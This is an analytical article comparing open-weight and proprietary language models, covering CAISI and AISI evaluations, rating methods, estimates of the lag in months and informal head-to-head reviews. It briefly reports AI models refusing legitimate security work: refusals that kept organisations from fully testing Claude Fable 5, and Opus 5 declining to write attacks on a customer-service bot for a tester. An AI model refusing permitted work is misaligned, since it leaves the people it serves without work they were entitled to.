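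The agency again started by reproducing the developer's scores, this time on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* lists 91.2 for GPQA, almost the same as the 91.4 in the table. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 with its weights stored at lower precision, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It therefore also wanted to check whether this quantization had made the model noticeably worse, and found that it had not, at least on these two tests.

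CAISI found that the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a short prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. According to Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, Z.ai used the same wording for its own competition mathematics results.

A loss of that size would lower GLM-5.2's OTIS-AIME score from 98.6 to roughly 89 to 94, moving it from above V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 to below both. V4 Pro's and GPT-5.5's scores are the same as in May, apart from rounding, so the agency probably carried them over and used Z.ai's prompt only for GLM-5.2. Using each developer's preferred prompt is defensible, but it makes a lead of one or two points in mathematics very weak evidence of which model is better.

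In a joint study, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while top US models averaged 76.2% (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026, as reported by Shen, 2026, in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5.

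### From many scores to one rating

CAISI combines results using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability $\theta$ and each task as a question with a difficulty $\delta$. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, $p$ is 50%. A statistical program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the tasks they share put all the models on a common scale. The May ratings draw on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

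The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, which works out as $e^{\theta-\delta}$. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales its ratings so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 is at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800, a difference of 460 points:

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

Suppose V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 then has about a 93% chance, or odds of 14 to 1. On a hard task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99% of the time. This is why the mathematics tests, where every model scores at least 90, barely distinguish the models.

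Each of the two ratings has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the multiplier is between 11 and 18. That range accounts for statistical noise, but not for the possibility that other benchmarks would have given a different result.

The formula uses one number to describe a model's ability at everything, which doesn't fit V4's results very well. V4's odds of success are about the same as GPT-5.5's on PUMaC, but GPT-5.5's are more than four times as high on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. None of these ratios reaches 14, because a benchmark's average includes tasks that are easy or impossible for both models, which shrinks the ratio. The rating of 800 is a compromise between V4's results in mathematics, which are close to the best, and its results on abstract puzzles, which are far behind.

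A separate worry is the small number of models. School exams have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many tasks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects the method in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They found, according to Bulut (2026) in *Model or Scaffold?*, that 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual tasks well, and 35 models is not many more.

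Abilities seem easier to estimate than difficulties. Bulut simulated leaderboards with roughly 30 to 50 entries, and the estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. On real results from SWE-bench Verified, a more flexible formula fitted the data better but ranked the entries almost identically. These results are a reason to trust rankings of models on one kind of task, but they don't establish whether hacking, olympiad problems and abstract puzzles belong on one scale.

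CAISI plots the ratings against release dates and fits one straight line to the record-setting American models and another to the Chinese ones. The lag in months is the horizontal distance between the lines.

### Three benchmarks and a simple harness

The most detailed criticism comes from Florian Brand, who writes about open models with Nathan Lambert. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute V4's low rating to three benchmarks and see a problem with each. CAISI tested V4 on only part of CTF-Archive and estimated the rest with its statistical model. PortBench is private. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the public leaderboard. Brand wrote most of this passage, and Lambert thinks proprietary models are further ahead than Brand does.

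Brand's arithmetic is correct. Without the three disputed tests, V4 averages 87.8 on the remaining six benchmarks and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2, so V4 would look roughly equal to a model two months older.

But the three tests also have the most room to tell strong models apart, and the individual objections are weaker than they first appear. ARC-AGI-2's unusual scoring applied to every model, so it is unlikely to account for a gap of 17 points. CAISI also committed to the list of benchmarks in advance. Lambert had expected something like this result. Days before V4 came out, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that open models were very far behind on a few unusual tests, including ARC-AGI-2, but did surprisingly well on countless others.

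PortBench is secret, so no outsider can check whether its tasks are fair or its grading is correct. As of May, CAISI had promised a detailed description but not provided one. DeepSeek's paper has the same weakness, since its Codeforces test and its 30 Chinese office tasks are also internal. The best available check is ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI added in July. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on it, a gap much like the one on PortBench, so PortBench's secrecy can't fully explain the gap there.

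CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so PortBench is also less secret from those two companies than from others. There is no sign that either company trained on the tasks.

Brand also objects to the harness. Developers train their models to work in products such as Claude Code, which have many tools and carefully written instructions, so a bare loop with a fixed token budget may understate what the models can do. Brand points out that benchmarks of this sort suggest AI can't yet port whole applications between languages, although the developers of Bun, a widely used programming tool, had already ported it from Zig to Rust in a million-line change.

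This probably lowers all the models' scores, but it is less clear why it would lower V4's in particular. DeepSeek's own harness for coding tests was almost as bare, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, though it allowed up to 500 steps.

Bulut used public results from SWE-bench Verified to measure how much the harness matters. Most models there appear in only one harness, so the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's. The useful evidence comes from 35 entries in which ten models and ten harnesses overlap. In those entries, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The sample is small, and the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The shares were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 88%, 8% and 4%.

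A model can still score badly with a particular harness. One company's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o got only 26% with it, compared with 38 to 39% in two others. DeepSeek-R1 is an even clearer case. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI got 25.4%, which it published with a December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA, which needs little or no harness, CAISI's score for R1 was slightly higher than DeepSeek's (72.6% against 71.5%). R1 was never very good at using tools, so a harness built around them presumably suited it badly.

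V4 is a much better agent than R1, and its SWE-bench score fell by about seven points, while R1's fell by 24. A harness effect of about seven points could easily reverse V4's three-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, but it would not close the 34-point gap to GPT-5.5.

### Weights and prices

CAISI weights its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. In the May table, mathematics has three benchmarks and abstract reasoning has only ARC-AGI-2, so ARC-AGI-2 counts three times as much as any mathematics benchmark. Brand objects to three of the nine benchmarks, and those three make up half the total weight.

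The raw percentages give an estimate of the effect. If all nine benchmarks count equally, V4 averages 72.1, Opus 4.6 averages 76.9 and GPT-5.5 averages 86.6. If the five domains count equally, the averages are 63.1, 70.7 and 83.1. Weighting the domains equally widens V4's deficit to GPT-5.5 from about 14 points to 20, but V4 is third either way. Neither weighting is the correct one, and a company that wants a mathematics tutor can ignore both and look at the mathematics rows.

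The choice of domains also makes the two evaluations hard to compare. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2, a test on which open models tend to do badly, out of the July ratings. V4 matched a model about eight months older and GLM-5.2 matched one about six months older, but part of that drop from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

CAISI's cost comparison favours V4 but includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. The agency excluded the others because they did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

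Excluding expensive models leaves out the comparison many buyers want, such as whether V4 is good enough to replace GPT-5.5 at a lower price. The figures also cover only tasks that both models solved, although customers pay for failed attempts too. They use DeepSeek's own prices, which were $1.74 per million new input tokens, $0.0145 for cached ones and $3.48 for output. Other companies that host V4 may charge different prices.

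### A government judging foreign rivals

CAISI works for a government that regards China as a competitor in AI, and its findings can affect policy. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, presented V4 as evidence that the American lead is holding and that US export controls are working. An agency in this position could slant its results, or just choose tests that favor American models.

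Some of the presentation does lean that way. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data showed a two-month lag, but didn't mention that the company itself had estimated three to six months. It also illustrated the disagreement with two charts. One shows benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, on which V4 is roughly level with American models. The other shows only those benchmarks from CAISI's own suite on which V4 trails. The full table is more balanced, since it includes the mathematics tests on which V4 beat Opus 4.6.

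The scores themselves show little sign of bias. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world. In the December 2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8%.

Private evaluators also put the models in a similar order. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 55, GLM-5.2 51 and V4 Pro 44. In hacking, the agency's result for GLM-5.2 implies that it is about four months behind proprietary models. Barry estimates a longer lag, six to seven months, for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

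The harder problem is that CAISI's July capability tests used versions of the American models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests. All the models, including GLM-5.2, still had the tendency to refuse that their developers had trained into them.

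This is the right choice for a government that wants to know what the strongest models could do, because a refusal would otherwise count as a lack of ability. It also avoids the refusals that kept other organisations from fully testing Claude Fable 5. The safeguards should make little difference in mathematics, but the published hacking scores may be for a product that the public cannot buy.

CAISI also ran ten ExploitBench tasks with safeguards set as they are for the public, and GLM-5.2 never refused. A security researcher whose requests keep triggering GPT-5.5's filters might therefore get more done with GLM-5.2, even though GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high without the filters.

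## Estimates of how many months open models trail

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and others have also estimated the lead of proprietary models in months. Estimates published between October 2025 and December 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of the spread comes from which tests the analysts chose and how they counted the time.

### Fixing a score and comparing dates

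The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, $s$.
2. Find the first proprietary model to reach that score and note its release date.
3. Find the first open-weight model to reach it and note that date too.
4. Subtract the first date from the second.

$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{proprietary}}(s)$$

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. If o1-preview was the first proprietary model to reach some score and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach it, the lag at that score is 130 days, or 4.3 months. Raschka gets the same 130 days for R1 from a composite of many benchmarks.

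Other tests give very different answers for the same models. In DeepSeek's own table, R1 scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than the December 17 version of the full o1, so on that test R1 was level with a version only 34 days older. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, combined several tests from that period and found that R1 fell 12 points short of OpenAI's model. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open-weight models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

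Open models trailed OpenAI's first reasoning models by one month, four months, eight and a half months or more than eleven months, depending on the test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks makes the result depend less on any one of them. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

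$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on it, and one with a capability of 142 should score 31%. CAISI's formula is similar, but it applies to single tasks and has no term for steepness.

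As in CAISI's method, a program estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so models don't all have to take the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a framework of this kind. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best proprietary and best open-weight scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI reported as around three, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted statistical ties as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, matched GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. The gap closed for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

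Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months. For each day of the year, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

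That rule is generous, because an open-weight model can count as level even if it is probably worse. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind. Epoch AI averaged over scores in its first estimate and over days in its second, and four months is well within the first estimate's margin of error.

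Mozilla used a different measure and got a similar answer. The testing organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after proprietary ones.

### Estimates for particular skills

Barry's estimate of six to seven months for hacking comes from a version of Epoch AI's index with additional security benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores and warn that some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

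Barry's estimate counts back from October, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai was already giving selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Counting back from that report gives a lag of roughly four to five months. On one benchmark, CyberGym, Axios lists GLM-5.3 ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a score of 84.5%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence,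 since it has few long simulations and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

### The Artificial Analysis indices and Raschka's figures

Artificial Analysis publishes two composite scores, and only one is suitable for measuring a lag over several years. The other, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of tests that the firm replaces as models outgrow them, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each category worth 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

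The Progress Index is meant to be comparable over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the same family of methods that CAISI uses. The index shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so a lag measured with it may differ at the cheaper settings that many customers use.

Raschka measures the lag using the Progress Index. He counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the release of the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

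Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. When the weights of Amazon's Ergo came out on December 1, its score of 323 put it 175 days behind Claude Fable 5, the model it matched.

A small change in score can change the estimated lag a lot, because the best proprietary score rises in steps. If Ergo had scored 14 points higher, it would have matched K3.1 Pro and its lag would have dropped from 175 days to 91. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on December 3, scored 368, which is 31 points above K3.1 Pro.

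### Public and private tests

In 2026, the people who run WeirdML applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions, which include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and METR's tasks.

For most benchmarks, the WeirdML team set a threshold at every five percentage points and compared the first proprietary and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The team excluded thresholds that no open-weight model had crossed, as well as those that an important model would probably have crossed first had it been tested on the benchmark. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted them once. This left about 110 data points.

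Deciding whether an untested model would have been first takes judgement, and the team left most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7. The team published Opus's reasons and overruled some of its decisions, always to include a data point that Opus had rejected. Opus is made by one of the companies in the comparison, which is a minor conflict of interest, but readers can look up any decision they doubt and recalculate the result.

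The team also describes several biases:

- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more proprietary models, which gives them more chances to be lucky and makes the lag look longer.
- OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies may have seen ARC-AGI questions when the organisers tested their models. Both could inflate proprietary scores on tests classed as private.
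- Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 are the developers' own.

None of these obviously accounts for a gap nearly twice as long on private tests. One possible explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder for the public benchmarks. They can do this without leaked answers because, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do more of this, and says its index may therefore understate the gap.

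The other explanation is poor hosting. Testers with secret questions don't want to send them to a Chinese developer's servers, so the WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI use other companies that promise not to keep the data. Some of these companies run the models with subtle faults, which would lower open-weight scores mainly on private tests.

CAISI's results for V4 Pro are evidence against hosting as the main cause. CAISI ran the weights itself, and V4 Pro still trailed Opus 4.6, with the largest gaps on the two held-out benchmarks. Epoch AI also lists outside hosts such as Fireworks and Together for some open-weight models. Its index uses many public tests, so hosting faults should have lowered some public scores as well.

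Training for public tests therefore seems the more likely of the two, but the private benchmarks differ from the public ones in other ways besides secrecy. All three benchmarks that the WeirdML team classes as reasoning tests are private, so open-weight models may just be worse at that kind of problem. In addition, only three of the nine public benchmarks had a single independent tester run every model under comparable settings. The others include scores that developers or volunteers submitted. A model may also deserve its high public scores. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* discusses whether that model's results are real and suggests, as the simplest explanation, that Z.ai is very good at its job.

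The WeirdML team speculates that the gap in everyday work is larger still, because the big proprietary companies have more customers to learn from and pay less attention to benchmarks. A little evidence for this comes from Epoch AI, which gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which the best proprietary models handled better. Eleven tasks at one organisation are too few to estimate the gap in months.

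### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities Index, average for 2023–2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index, average for January–May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private tests | 8 |
| WeirdML team | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| WeirdML team | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
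| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Agent tasks, time to match Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | November 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 (64 days) |
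| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro a month later | 3.1 (93 days) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo at release | 5.7 (175 days) |

Raschka's figure of 64 days is the lowest partly because it measures the lag on the day the best open-weight model's weights came out, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI's May average also includes the days after each release, when the lag grows.

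The WeirdML team's method raises its estimate of the gap. A strong new open model often crosses several thresholds at once, including low ones that proprietary models passed long before, and the team counts the gap at each. For example, the team counted a gap of about ten months for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, although it agrees that the model was less than ten months behind. Raschka would count only the gap at the model's actual score.

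The estimate also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro in late October, before it published the weights. Using that date would cut Raschka's 64 days to between 50 and 60. The earlier date suits customers who only want to use the model through a service, but anyone who wanted to run it privately had to wait for the weights.

All the estimates so far, except the one by Cloutier and colleagues, look backward. They measure the age of the proprietary model that today's best open-weight model can match. People often want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best proprietary model, but nobody can measure that until one does. An average of past catch-up times doesn't answer the question either, because it leaves out the proprietary scores that open-weight models have yet to reach, and those may take the longest to match.

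Laboratories also hold models back, and outsiders can only date a model from its release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Measuring from that date would raise Ergo's lag from 175 days to 289, but this ignores the time Amazon must also have spent between finishing Ergo and publishing it. The lag should be adjusted by the difference between the two delays, which is unknown.

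### Eras and the trend

Cloutier and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to measuring several years of progress with one set of tests. They argue that people design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, and developers then improve on it until every strong model scores near the top and the results are no longer informative. GSM8K's school arithmetic problems could distinguish Llama 2 from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but they can't distinguish Kimi K3 from Fable 5.

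They therefore divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use separate tests for each. Within an era, they scale each benchmark so that the best score is 100, average the results and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first proprietary model. In the reasoning era, this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to the updated R1. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

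The authors conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Their figures show a smaller drop, since 4.8 months is 56% of 8.5 months and six months is 71% of it. Three eras are also very few to establish a trend. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. For example, by the time GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, Anthropic had already released Fable 5.

The division into eras helps because an index that covers many years has to connect GPT-4 to GPT-6 through a chain of overlapping tests, and it only works if one number can describe both. But the choice of when an era starts and which tests represent it can move the result by months. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the authors' agent tests, yet they date the era from Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable.

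Other evidence on the trend is mixed. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking is down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But the WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since then on both public and private tests. Its analysis predates Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which may have changed the trend.

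K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built for the agent era, which would put the lag close to zero. They still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks capture real work well.

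## Head-to-head tests by individuals and by public vote

Many people choose between two models by giving both the same tasks and seeing which answers they prefer. Reviewers and bloggers publish trials like this after every big release, and the website Arena turns millions of similar comparisons into a ranking. Both kinds of test can reveal qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as whether an answer is easy to follow. But a single reviewer rarely makes enough comparisons to tell which of two good models is better, and developers can tune a model to win votes.

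*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) calls informal head-to-head testing "vibe-testing". In its survey of 51 volunteers, 82% had done this, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and 92% of them used AI every day, so the results reflect the habits of enthusiasts.

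### DeepSeek-R1 against o1

Ten days after R1's release, *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1* (Lee, 2025) compared R1 with two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Lee used R1 for free on DeepSeek's website and paid OpenAI $200 for o1's "Pro mode". All three models correctly answered simple brain teasers, such as whether 40 dice can add up to 250.

Lee then tested the models on the ten public questions from SimpleBench, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. o1 got five right, Gemini four and R1 three. In one question, a woman stacks five ham sandwiches in Room A, tapes the top one to the end of her walking stick and walks to Room B, and the model must say how many whole sandwiches are now in each room. o1 correctly answered four in Room A and none in Room B, since a sandwich taped to a stick falls apart. R1 and Gemini missed this.

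Lee concluded that R1 matched Google's model and was worse than o1 in Pro mode, but was very impressive for its price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for ordinary o1. The trial used o1 in Pro mode, so it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's claim that R1 was comparable to ordinary o1.

The SimpleBench result is weak evidence for any ranking. Two models that each had an independent 40% chance of getting any question right would differ by two or more points in about half of ten-question trials. Lee's figure for R1 was still accurate, as Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* lists the original R1 at 31% on SimpleBench. But a model with that accuracy would score one out of ten about 11% of the time, and five out of ten just as often.

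TechWiser compared R1 with o1 on five prompts. One was a puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A says that B is a knave, B says that C is a knight, and C says that A is a knight. If A is a knight, then B is lying, so C is a knave and C's claim that A is a knight is false, which is a contradiction. Assuming A is a knave also leads to a contradiction, so the puzzle has no solution.

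Both models worked this out, o1 in 16 seconds and R1 in 120. Beebom's *ChatGPT o1 vs DeepSeek R1* got a similar result when it asked the models to measure four litres with six- and twelve-litre jugs, which is impossible because the jugs can only measure multiples of six. Puzzles that both models solve can't show which one reasons better, but they can reveal differences in speed and presentation. TechWiser found R1's explanation much easier to understand.

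### Kimi K3 against Claude

In July 2026, Tom's Guide's *I gave Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 15 impossible prompts* declared Kimi K3 the winner by eight prompts to seven. Most of the prompts were about software engineering or business technology. One was to summarize trends in business software without using the letters "e" or "t" in the final paragraph. Anyone can check the result, which was that K3 avoided both letters and Opus 5 did not.

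The other verdicts depended more on taste, and the reviewer's standards changed from prompt to prompt. K3 won one prompt for going beyond the question, but Opus 5 lost another for doing the same. One prompt asked the models to modernise old code, but the article shows no code attached. Opus 5 made up an example and won, while K3 gave general guidance without making assumptions. On a prompt about attacks on a customer-service bot, Opus 5 won partly because it declined to write the attacks, though a security tester might well have preferred K3's answer.

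The summary doesn't match the results either. It praises Opus 5 for identifying logical fallacies and recommends K3 for rigid data schemas, but K3 won the prompt on fallacies and Opus 5 won the one on a schema. If the reviewer had judged any one of K3's eight wins differently, Opus 5 would have won overall.

Schmalbach, a software developer, ran a much more careful test in *Kimi K3 Is Already Close to Claude on a Real Coding Task*. K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got the same task in a copy of a private code repository, with the history removed so that they couldn't look up the original solution. They had to write a program that checks an article against a list of required facts, forbidden words and length limits, then connect it to an existing system.

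Schmalbach's own tests covered eight requested behaviours. For example, the program must not accept "980" when the required fact is "98". All three models passed all eight. Schmalbach then tried to break the finished programs with four further tests:

- a link whose address contains brackets
- a heading marked by a line of hyphens underneath
- an impossible setting, with the minimum length above the maximum
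- a required date with a line break in the middle, which should not count as an exact match

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Pi, through OpenRouter |
| Effort setting | xhigh | max | max |
| Requested behaviours | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Further tests | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Time | 9 min 50 s | 14 min 56 s | 17 min 19 s |
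| Reported cost | – | $8.32 | $0.98 |

This is good evidence that K3 could do a job of this size, since one success is enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence for Schmalbach's conclusion that K3 and Fable 5 did not differ meaningfully in quality, because each model made only one attempt at one task, and they ran in different harnesses. The score on the further tests also depends on which weaknesses Schmalbach thought to look for. The costs aren't quite comparable, since K3's is an actual charge and Fable's is the tool's estimate of what the work would have cost through the API.

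### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose two models are equally good, so that each has a 50% chance of winning any prompt. There are 1,024 equally likely ways for ten prompts to turn out, and a particular model wins at least seven of them in 176:

$$P(\text{at least 7 of 10}) = \frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{1024} \approx 17\%$$

The other model has the same chance, so one of them wins by 7–3 or more 34% of the time. With 15 prompts and no ties, the closest possible result is 8–7, which two equal models produce 39% of the time. The Tom's Guide score is therefore what you would expect from a reviewer who liked both models equally.

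Now suppose that users really do prefer one model, but only in 55% of comparisons. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The number needed falls quickly as the preference gets stronger, to about 190 for a 60% preference and 47 for a 70% preference.

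Small trials can detect big differences. Two equally good models would split ten comparisons 9–1 or 10–0, in either direction, only about 2% of the time. Someone who compared R1 with an ordinary chatbot on ten hard mathematics problems could easily have found a real difference, because the two models' scores on such problems were very far apart. The same ten problems would have been nearly useless for comparing R1 with o1, because their scores were close.

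The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they often aren't. Ten requests for web pages are closer to one test of web design than to ten tests of general ability. Most reviewers also take a single answer to each prompt, although the same model can answer well on one run and badly on the next. Repeating each prompt reduces the effect of this variation, but it doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of prompts.

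### Unequal settings and mistaken identity

Reviewers nearly always know which model wrote which answer. That matters little when a program checks the results, as in Schmalbach's trial, but it could easily sway a judgement of which of two reports reads better. A script that hides the names and shuffles the order would remove most of the problem, though regular users may still recognise a model's style.

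Head-to-head tests often don't give the two models equal settings. Second Talent tested Kimi against Claude on three tasks in November 2026, and Claude won six points to five. The test compared the paid Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort with the free Kimi K2.6, three releases behind Moonshot's best model, in instant mode. This may be a fair comparison for someone choosing between a free account and a paid one, but it reveals little about how the two companies' best models compare.

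With open-weight models, people can also test the wrong model by accident. DeepSeek used R1 to train several much smaller models, as *On DeepSeek's r1* notes, and put "R1" in their names. One of them has 7 billion parameters, about 1% as many as R1. Anyone who has run "R1" on an ordinary laptop has almost certainly run one of these smaller models, since the full model is far too big.

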